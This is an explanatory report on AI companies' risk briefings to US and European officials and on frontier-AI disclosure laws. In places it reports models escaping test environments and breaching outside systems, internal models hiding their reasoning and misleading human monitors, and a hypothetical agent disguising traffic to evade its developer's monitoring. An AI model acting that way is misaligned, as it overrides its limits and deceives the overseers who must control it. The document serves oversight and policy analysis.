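# Disclosure rules for AI companies' briefings on risk to regulators, legislators and the public

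## What is a company briefing on AI risk, and why is it hard to check?

A company briefing on AI risk is any communication in which a developer (a company that trains AI models) tells officials, legislators or the public what its models can do and what harm could result. It may be a legal filing, testimony, a blog post or a private conversation. Most briefings concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Governments rely heavily on these briefings because the people who build a model usually learn about its abilities and failures before anyone else. Disclosure rules determine which of these facts a developer must share, with whom, and how accurately.

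### The briefings of April 2026

On Thursday 23 April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions. Both companies had new models that were unusually skilled at cybersecurity. Anthropic was withholding its model, Mythos Preview, from public release because it could quickly find and exploit serious software flaws, while OpenAI had chosen to release GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers. The public knows about the sessions largely from Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026), which relied on an unnamed committee aide. According to the aide, the companies discussed what the models meant for the security of critical infrastructure. They also discussed a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale.

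Axios did not report who asked for the meetings. The aide spoke of "proactive engagement with these companies", which could mean that the committee called the companies in or that they offered to come. Anthropic called its session part of an ongoing engagement with congressional staff. OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, and also the White House. This makes it seem more likely that OpenAI offered the briefings than that it was summoned, though nobody has confirmed this.

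An outsider cannot learn from this account which test results the companies presented, what the staff asked, or whether the two companies agreed with each other. In June the committee published a summary of its recent work on AI, *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026), which covers two public hearings, an investigation and two closed demonstrations, but not the April staff briefings. There is a good reason for some of this secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model attacks unrepaired software would help an attacker. But it also excludes outsiders who might have noticed an error.

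Slightly more leaked from a session on 13 May, when Anthropic demonstrated Mythos live to members of the same committee. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) relied on an aide who asked for anonymity and a second unnamed person. The committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, and the Republican chairman of its cybersecurity subcommittee, Andy Ogles, told reporters for CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos* that they had missed the session. The committee's Democrats were asking for a classified briefing of their own. Six weeks later, the committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, recalled that Anthropic's people had told the model to find a vulnerability in a bank and empty the accounts, "and it then went and did it".

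The demonstration was striking to watch, but Garbarino's account leaves out most of what we would need to judge it, including what sort of mock bank it was, what defences it had, how many attempts had failed beforehand and how much help the model received. He and the aide both came away convinced that federal agencies need access to models like Mythos. They may well be right, but that conclusion also benefits the company that sells the model.

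### Forms of briefing, by audience

Regulators and other executive agencies receive the most formal material: filings (some of which state and European law now requires), incident notices, and answers to an agency's requests for information. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) set out what such reports could usefully contain. They list three categories: development and deployment (training runs, computing resources and expected uses), risks and harms (including test results, accidents and near misses), and mitigations (including failures of the developer's internal procedures). They would share the commercially sensitive material on development only with government, and let other developers and independent experts see the rest.

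*The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes a new process between AI companies and the White House that could influence how the industry develops advanced models. Many details of the process remain confidential, so an agency may know a good deal that Congress and the public do not.

Legislators hear from developers in several ways, of which testimony at a public hearing leaves the best record for later checking. The witness submits a written statement in advance, summarises it aloud and takes questions. The chair can choose whether to put the witness under oath, and the committee commonly publishes a transcript. The invitation is often public too. In November 2025 a congressional committee announced, in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), that it had written to three companies about a hearing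 on 17 December. The hearing was prompted by a cyber campaign against at least 30 organisations. Anthropic had disclosed the campaign itself, and CyberScoop reported that the members commended the company for doing so. They had asked for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but the witness who came was Logan Graham, who runs the company's Frontier Red Team, which probes its models for dangerous abilities.

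House rules give each member five minutes to question each witness, which is little time to find out how someone ran an experiment. Members can follow up in writing. After a House hearing in June 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark answered further questions in a document dated eleven weeks later (Clark 2025, *Questions for the Record*).

Letters are the next step down in formality. In August 2026 Ogles and the senior Democrat on his subcommittee, Delia Ramirez, wrote to OpenAI asking for a briefing. According to MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026), they were responding to reports that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and compromised other organisations' systems. Unlike in April, it is publicly known who asked and why. A week later Representative Greg Casar led dozens of members in demanding more information from OpenAI and Anthropic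 about their recent security failures. Both companies replied, but according to Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), neither reply met the standard of transparency the members had asked for. A letter cannot compel an answer, but committees have tools that can, including depositions and subpoenas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026). The manual is chiefly about oversight of the executive branch, but it notes that the lessons generally apply to private companies as well.

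Another kind of briefing is the voluntary private meeting, where the developer has the most say over the agenda. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to brief the administration and lawmakers on his company's next generation of models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). By the time he met the lawmakers, he also had a security breach to discuss, as The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026) reported. The same conversation therefore combined a product preview, an accident report and a discussion of future regulation.

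The public gets system cards, blog posts, interviews and, increasingly, long essays by chief executives. On 30 November 2026 Amodei published one disclosing that Anthropic would delay the initial training of a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Hours later Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argued in their own essay for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* covered both essays and mentioned that Anthropic had gone public two weeks earlier. Shareholders are now another audience for Amodei to consider when he describes a risk.

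### Why the listener depends on the speaker

Suppose a developer tells a committee staffer that its new model "cannot reliably break into a well-defended network". That claim rests on an evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. The developer usually chooses those conditions, including which networks to use, how long the model may work, what software tools it gets, whether the safeguards are on, and how many attempts count as one trial.

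These choices can change the result substantially. For example, if a hypothetical model succeeds in one attempt out of ten and gets ten independent tries at the same target, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A developer could accurately report either 10% or 65%. Which figure matters depends on whether a real attacker could keep trying, and a listener who hears only one number, without the rule for counting, can't work out the other.

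The developer also holds the logs, the step-by-step records of what the model did during a test. Without them, someone who has only a summary can't tell whether the model failed because the task was too hard for it or because a tool crashed.

The public learns about evaluations mostly from system cards, the documents that developers publish with their models to report tests and safeguards. Developers interpret the results using a safety framework, a written policy on how the company assesses and manages severe risks. A framework might, for instance, require stricter security before the release of a model that can carry out a certain kind of attack. The same company therefore typically runs the test, writes the standard and decides whether the model has met it. This isn't improper in itself, and someone has to set the first standards in a young field, but an outsider who doubts the conclusion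 has to dispute the company's test, its standard and its judgment.

Briefings are even harder to check when they cover models that have not been released. Developers use many models internally before releasing them, a practice known as internal deployment, and may never sell some of them. Outsiders can test a product once it is on the market. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reported that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards of four popular AI services within 12 hours of testing. They cannot do this with a model that exists only on the developer's own computers. In late 2026 the public heard that some internal models had concealed how they reached their answers or had given human monitors misleading explanations. This came out because more than two dozen people talked to Axios, whose report IBTimes UK's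 *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relayed. Such anonymous claims are hard to weigh. In reply, an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that might slow its releases.

A government can avoid some of these difficulties by obtaining the model itself. Government Executive reported that two senior senators on the Intelligence Committee learned about Mythos from the general who heads the National Security Agency, which had access to the model. The federal agency in charge of civilian cyber defence reportedly lacked full access at the time. Such access often requires permission, sometimes from others as well as the developer. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British government testers until it could ensure that American systems were secure,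 according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

Even with access, a government needs people who can interpret what they see, and developers employ a large share of them. Kolt and colleagues describe an "inherent information deficit" between industry and government, and say governments have yet to develop the skill of receiving and using safety reports. They contrast AI with aviation, where regulators may conduct broad inspections of new aircraft technology. Their paper illustrates the shortage, since three of its ten authors either worked at Google DeepMind, a leading developer, or did the research there.

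### Four ways to mislead

A listener in this position can come to believe something false in several ways, only one of which requires a lie. For example, a developer might test a new model twenty times on a sealed computer, and the model might break out and reach the internet in three of the first ten trials.

- **False statement.** An executive tells a committee that the model has never left its test computer.
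- **Half-truth.** The executive says that the model stayed inside in each of the last ten trials. It did. The engineers had taken away its networking tools before those ten, and the executive leaves that out.
- **Pure omission.** The executive spends an hour with the committee on export controls for computer chips. Nobody raises the subject of containment and the executive does not volunteer it.
- **Selective disclosure.** The developer describes the three breakouts to an intelligence agency, then publishes a system card that contains only the tests that went well.

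The distinction between a half-truth and a pure omission comes from securities law. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a half-truth as a statement that is true as far as it goes but lacks critical qualifying information, and a pure omission as silence that the circumstances give no special meaning. The justices compared a child who does not tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert, a passage the law firm Labaton highlights in *The Supreme Court's Macquarie Infrastructure Decision*. The distinction depends heavily on the circumstances. If a staffer in the chip meeting asks the executive whether anything has gone wrong in testing, and the executive answers with a story about a billing error, the omission has become a half-truth.

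Selective disclosure overlaps with the other categories. The system card in the example is a half-truth if it presents its tests as the full set, and may be only an omission if it doesn't. The term is still useful because it draws attention to differences in what a company tells different audiences, which nobody can detect from a single meeting.

The routes also differ in how an outsider might catch them. An outsider could catch the false statement by checking the logs. To catch the half-truth, a listener has to know or guess that a qualifying fact exists, and ask for it. A pure omission gives the listener no statement to check. Selective disclosure comes to light when two audiences compare what they were told, which is difficult and sometimes illegal when briefings are classified or confidential.

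### Distortion in both directions

AI companies can have commercial reasons both to play down the dangers of their products and to exaggerate them, and critics have accused them of both. A developer that admits to a serious risk may face a delayed release, a lawsuit, a new law or a falling share price. But in AI, unusually, danger and commercial value often come from the same ability. A model that can break into a bank can also find the bank's weak points before a criminal does, and customers will pay for that.

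Anthropic's position in April 2026 shows how the incentive to look powerful can arise. The company was suing the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it after a dispute over how the military could use its AI. It was also in talks with the administration, and Axios' *Anthropic's peace talks* (2026) reported that officials recognised the power of its model Mythos. A source close to the negotiations argued that it would be "grossly irresponsible" for the government to go without it. On the day of that report, a White House official said that the president's chief of staff would meet Amodei about the model (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). Every impressive fact about Mythos therefore strengthened the company's bargaining position, and its listeners had reason to ask for the underlying results. None of this is evidence that Anthropic overstated anything.

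Developers also have a stake in the rules their briefings help to shape. In October 2026 Anthropic was privately offering lawmakers a draft AI bill. It would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also override certain state laws, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. One legal expert called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a competing House bill. OpenAI had given the most support to a set of Senate negotiations that Anthropic viewed with scepticism, according to Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026). A company that wants Congress to pass a particular bill has a reason to stress the risks that bill addresses and to say less about others.

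A single briefing can contain both kinds of distortion. To help sales, a developer might exaggerate how well its model finds software flaws and say little about how often the model has escaped its test environment. A listener who assumes only that companies hide bad news would allow for the omission but still believe the exaggeration.

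## What must a developer report, to whom and by when?

Four laws set out what a developer must report about the risks of its most capable models. As of early December 2026, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act apply, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Under the state laws, developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. They must also report accidents and risks from internal models to an authority, which keeps those reports largely confidential. Under the EU's law, developers send almost everything to the authority. None of the state laws requires a report when a model breaks into another company's computers, if nobody is hurt and the model did not deceive its developer.

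### Who must report, and since when

The three state laws share most of their definitions. SB 53, whose full text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later rounds of training count towards the total. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

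Large developers have most of the duties. A smaller frontier developer, such as a well-funded start-up with few sales, must still publish basic facts about each release and report serious accidents. But California's penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers, so a start-up that hid a serious accident would break the law without risking a fine under it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have the same gap. California caps the fine at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations.

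New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendments brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists two remaining differences in scope: New York exempts academic institutions, and its act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The second limit probably excludes very few models, since New Yorkers use all the major ones.

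Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Most duties begin on 1 January 2027, but the requirements for a safety framework and an annual independent audit start on 1 January 2028. During 2027, developers must therefore summarise, in their report on each new model, assessments made under a framework that Illinois won't yet require. The large developers already have frameworks, though, because California requires them.

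The EU threshold for coverage is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, according to a comparison that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, updated on 28 July 2026. The European AI Office can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents with these models. This duty is easy to confuse with the one in Article 73, which applies separately to high-risk AI systems, as the European Commission (2025) explained in draft guidance.

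Most of the detail on European reporting duties comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed this chapter, while Meta declined and must show in some other way that it complies with the EU AI Act. Non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, according to Commission guidelines quoted in Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026). The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

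### What the public gets to read

In California, a large frontier developer must publish its safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model could be dangerous, uses outside testers, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of internal use. The company sets its own thresholds, but the attorney general can sue if it doesn't comply with them. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

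California requires developers only to describe their approach to ten subjects. New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten, presumably because a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one.

The second public document is the transparency report. A developer must publish one before or at the same time as it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. For every frontier developer, the report has to give:

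- the company's website and a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date, languages and types of output;
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions on using it.

The information that every frontier developer must put in its transparency report is not very informative. Only large frontier developers must add the more useful part, which summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow their framework. A company that already publishes system cards can put all the required information there instead of writing a separate report.

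"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A developer need not assess other harms, such as damage to users' mental health, for the transparency report.

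The word "summaries" also lets the developer choose much of what to include. For the hypothetical model discussed earlier, a transparency report could give either the 10% or the 65% success rate, because SB 53 doesn't require the developer to give the number of attempts, the tools the model had, or whether its safeguards were on. A report that gave only the lower figure might still break the separate ban on misleading statements, but nobody could tell from the report alone. Illinois requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, to make the developer's claims easier to verify. This will help people who compare many reports, but it doesn't require the developer to include more facts.

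The duty to produce a transparency report begins when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use. A model that stays inside the company doesn't need a report, however capable it is, and neither does one shared with an outside company mainly for testing.

Europeans have a weaker right to information than Californians. According to METR, a developer that has signed the Code must publish summaries of its framework and model reports only if, and to the extent, needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Since the large developers release most of the same models in both places, Europeans can usually read the Californian documents instead.

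### What only the authority receives

Every three months, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The office is better known for coordinating the response to wildfires and earthquakes, and it will need unusual expertise to judge these summaries.

The duty applies to "any assessment", so the developer summarises whatever assessments it has made. Its framework must explain how it assesses the risks of internal use, so it can't ignore the subject entirely, but it largely decides how often and how thoroughly to assess them. It may also replace the three-month cycle with "another reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing. New York's act lets a developer change the schedule only if the state agrees, and the Illinois wording seems to require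 the same.

Reports in those states will go to a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Large developers must also register with these bodies by filing a statement that names the company, its main owners and its contacts for officials. The statement gives officials someone to call at short notice but contains no information about the models.

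The European document is the most demanding. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a developer that has signed the Code must submit a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office before placing a model on the market. The report must describe the model's architecture, capabilities and intended operation, and document how the developer identified, analysed and reduced the systemic risks, according to METR. It also covers the safeguards and any involvement of independent evaluators.

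The developer must then justify why the remaining risks are acceptable. An SB 53 transparency report can give only the results of an assessment, but a European report must contain an argument that an official can challenge. This could make the European report much more valuable, but only if the AI Office has people with the time and skill to challenge it.

### Redactions, and whether the rest comes out

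All three state laws let a developer redact its public documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

These are reasonable grounds for redaction, but the developer alone makes the first decision about what to redact, and "trade secrets" could cover much of what an outsider would need to check a test. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to send the unredacted version to the state, so the attorney general would have to know enough to demand it. The statutes also don't set a date for making the redacted passages public. After five years the developer may delete them, unless another law prevents it.

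Starting in 2028, Illinois' auditors will be able to see unredacted documents. The New York State Senate's *Section 1429 Rulemaking authority* (2026) allows the state's new office to consider further reporting or publication requirements, including information about what happened after an incident.

Incident reports and internal-use summaries are even less accessible, because all three states exempt them from their public-records laws. Journalists and researchers therefore have no right to see them. California's legislature justified the exemption in SB 53 by saying that these documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Officials may share incident reports with certain other parts of government, which in California's case include the governor, the legislature and federal agencies.

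The public will get an annual report from each state with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. California's first is due from 1 January 2027, New York's from 1 January 2028 and Illinois' by 1 January 2029. Because there are few frontier developers, a state may struggle to say anything useful without revealing which company an incident involved, for example if two companies report three incidents in a year.

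### When the clock starts

The laws differ most on accidents. The table gives the deadline for the first report, and the event that starts the clock.

| Law | What happened | When the clock starts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | The developer determines that one has occurred, or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
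| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | The developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The developer discovers that risk | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
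| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The developer becomes aware | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | The developer becomes aware | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | The developer becomes aware | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | The developer becomes aware | 15 days | AI Office |

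California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it, so they don't have to report incidents they never find. A developer that reviews its models' activity every night will find more incidents to report than one that reviews a small sample each month, and may therefore look more dangerous. SB 53 requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify incidents, but they write those descriptions themselves.

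A second weakness of "discovering" is that a company could have most of the evidence and put off drawing the conclusion. New York and Illinois address this by starting the clock when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, though Illinois' wording is clearer. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) has two starting points joined by "or", so a developer could try to argue that its 72 hours began only when it made a formal determination. The bill's sponsor evidently didn't intend this, since his announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, describes a duty to report whenever a developer has that reasonable belief. Even Illinois' wording doesn't help if nobody has read the logs.

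The Code goes further by requiring developers to look for incidents. They must monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report problems to them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The state laws partly substitute for this by letting members of the public report incidents directly to the authority, but this works only for incidents that somebody outside the company can see.

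Suspicion can be enough to require a report in Europe too. ALLAI points out that the two-day deadline for infrastructure disruptions applies when the developer reasonably suspects that its model caused the disruption. Two or three days is too short to understand a complicated failure, but a first report doesn't have to explain everything. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a European developer that lacks some of the information reports what it knows and records that the rest is missing.

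In all three states, a report gives the date, why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to. A European report is more detailed, covering the chain of events, the harm, the model's role, the root cause and the corrective measures. The developer must also update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

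European rules also cover smaller disasters. Suppose a model carried out a cyberattack by itself and destroyed equipment at a power station, causing $200 million of damage and no injuries. The developer would have to tell the AI Office within two days. It might not have to report the attack to the American states, because the damage is less than $1 billion.

### A break-in where nobody is hurt

For a less dramatic case, suppose a developer is using hacking exercises to test an agent, a model that can take actions such as running programs. The agent finds a gap in the test network and reaches the internet. It breaks into the servers of an unrelated software company and copies some files. Nobody is hurt, and the clean-up costs $400,000. Members of Congress wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 about reports of a similar incident.

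The three states define a critical safety incident in the same way, so we need to check the event only once. It would have to fit at least one of four descriptions:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. Nobody touched the weights here.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of event, but $400,000 is one 2,500th of the damage in the definition. A crash in the victim's share price wouldn't help, since the statutes exclude lost equity value.
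3. The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury. It did lose control, but there were no injuries.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth could apply. If the agent used a connection that an engineer had left open, it deceived nobody, and the developer does not have to file an incident report with the states. If the agent disguised its traffic to get past the developer's monitoring software, that looks like deception. The exemption for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and this one was designed to elicit hacking.

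The remaining question is whether the episode demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer makes this judgment first, and it has an obvious interest in the answer. It could argue that copying a few files is little evidence about the risk of disasters that kill 50 people. I think the more natural reading is that the episode counts, because the clause seems meant to capture warnings like a model concealing an attack from its own developer. But a company that preferred not to report would still have an argument to make in court.

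Europe is more likely to require a report. The closest fit is the five-day category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which requires neither an injury nor a billion dollars of damage. It is unclear what counts as serious, since the Code leaves the criteria for reporting incidents open, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*. The duty to report may also depend on whether the model is on the market yet. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before their release, although METR reads the safety duties as binding any company whose model "is or will be" deployed in the EU. If the agent runs on a model already on sale in Europe and the breach is serious, the developer should report it within five days. If the model is unreleased, the developer can at least argue that it doesn't have to report the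 breach.

The deadlines also depend on when the developer is considered to have learned of the incident. Suppose the version in which the agent disguised its traffic qualifies in Illinois, New York and California. The break-in happens on 1 March 2027. On 10 March an engineer finds logs that strongly suggest what the agent did, and on 20 March an internal investigation confirms it. Illinois' deadline is 13 March, because the logs were enough for a reasonable belief. New York's is probably the same, but a developer that counted from its formal determination would claim to have until 23 March. California's is 25 March if the engineer "discovered" the incident, or 4 April if the investigators did. If the engineer never opens the logs, none of these reporting periods begins.

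California's Office of Emergency Services could still learn of the version without deception from a quarterly summary, if the developer treats the test as internal use and assesses the risk it revealed. The public would not see that summary. The software company might discover the intrusion and announce it, but may not know that an AI model was responsible.

### The voluntary layer

Companies give governments some information without any legal duty to do so. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.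 If an auditor found a serious problem, the accord would therefore give neither the public nor any agency a legal right to hear about it.

Testing agreements let governments try models themselves. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release, with the developers' cooperation. But governments can lose access that depends on cooperation. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to hold models back from the British testers.

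Britain has little to fall back on if that happens, because no statute there requires frontier developers to report on their models' risks. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one.

### Whether federal law has displaced the state laws

The state laws still appear to stand in early December 2026, though the strongest evidence is slightly older. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* records that Governor Gavin Newsom cited "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" when he signed SB 53. There was still no such framework in July 2026, when Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) described the three state laws as essentially a national framework, created without federal action. In October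 Anthropic was still offering lawmakers a draft bill to override certain state laws, which would have been unnecessary if Congress had already overridden them.

The president has also tried to weaken state regulation through an executive order of December 2025, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can lead to lawsuits, but it doesn't repeal state statutes. Neither does the White House Accord, which is voluntary.

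If Congress does act, SB 53, by its own terms, will not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. A federal standard could also replace some state filings without pre-empting state law. Each of the three states can designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least substantially equivalent to its own, and a developer that follows those rules then complies with the state's requirement. New York would still require a copy of each report at the same time as the federal authorities receive it. California's statute has no such condition, so the state's emergency office could receive less information than it does now.

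## When is a misleading briefing unlawful?

A misleading briefing is most clearly unlawful when a developer gives it to investors in a prospectus, or to the European Commission in answer to a formal request. California also forbids developers to mislead people about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Legislators have the least protection. The main federal law against false statements probably doesn't cover a briefing that a developer volunteers to congressional staff outside an investigation, even if the developer deliberately lies.

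### An example: "no evidence"

Suppose a large frontier developer tests whether its new model can get out of a sealed test environment. In 200 runs with the company's standard settings, it never does. In another 50 runs, engineers give the model more time and extra software tools, and it reaches the open internet twice. The logs record both escapes. The company then tells its audience that "our testing found no evidence that the model leaves its test environment".

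Whether this is false depends on what "our testing" covers. Most listeners would take it to mean all 250 runs, which would make the sentence false. The company's lawyers could reply that it refers to the standard test. On that reading the sentence is accurate but leaves out something the listener needs to know, which makes it a half-truth. They could also argue that nobody had read the logs from the other 50 runs, so the testing had "found" nothing.

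The missing runs matter a lot because the model, given more time and tools, escaped in 4% of them. A customer who plans to leave the model working overnight would care much more about that result than about the runs with no escapes. Even without the missing runs, "no evidence" is weaker than it sounds, because a model that never escapes in 200 independent runs could still have a true escape rate as high as about 1.5% (at 95% confidence).

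A law against misleading statements probably covers this sentence, but one that forbids only false statements may not. The laws also differ in how much the speaker must have known.

### California's ban on misleading statements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, or about how they manage that risk. SB 53 doesn't define "materially", but a fact is usually material if it is important enough to affect the recipient's judgement. The bill also forbids large frontier developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The wording doesn't limit the ban to formal reports, so it could cover a blog post, an interview or a private meeting.

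Because the ban covers misleading statements, the company can't defend itself just by showing that "our testing" meant the standard runs. But the ban applies only to statements, so a developer that says nothing about containment hasn't broken it, although it may have broken its duty to summarise its risk assessments.

The company's best argument is probably that the sentence isn't about catastrophic risk, because a model reaching the internet from a test computer falls far short of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. That argument is weak if the sentence appears in a transparency report's summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, since SB 53 lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer" among the dangers to assess. A court could more easily accept it if the sentence appeared in a blog post about how well the model does office work.

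SB 53 exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions. If the writer of the sentence knew about the two escapes and left them out to reassure readers, she did not act in good faith. If she instead relied on a summary from the testing team that mentioned only the standard runs, she was honest, but a court would still have to decide whether she was reasonable. When a claim covers all of a company's testing, it seems fair to expect the writer to ask the testers whether they had run anything else.

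The act doesn't specify whose good faith counts. In a large company, one person may see the escapes, another may summarise the tests, and an executive who has spoken to neither may give the briefing. If only the executive's state of mind matters, a company could protect itself by keeping its speakers poorly informed. A court could prevent this by finding it unreasonable to make claims in a briefing without asking the people who know, but courts have had less than a year to interpret the act.

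Before passing the ban, legislators added the exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and he would first have to learn about the other 50 runs.

Similar bans in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes New York's ban in almost the same words as California's. Illinois's law also has a good-faith exception and gives private citizens no right to sue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

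A ban on misleading statements may make developers say less. The discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that companies are safest not talking about catastrophic risk. This is a real drawback, particularly for interviews and essays, which no law requires. But the exemption protects a speaker who is candid about what she knows and doesn't know, and large developers can't stay silent in their transparency reports. The ban probably discourages confident claims more than cautious ones.

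### Statements to customers

Consumer-protection law is stricter about honest mistakes. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices in commerce. Under the policy the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and to affect that person's decisions about a product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

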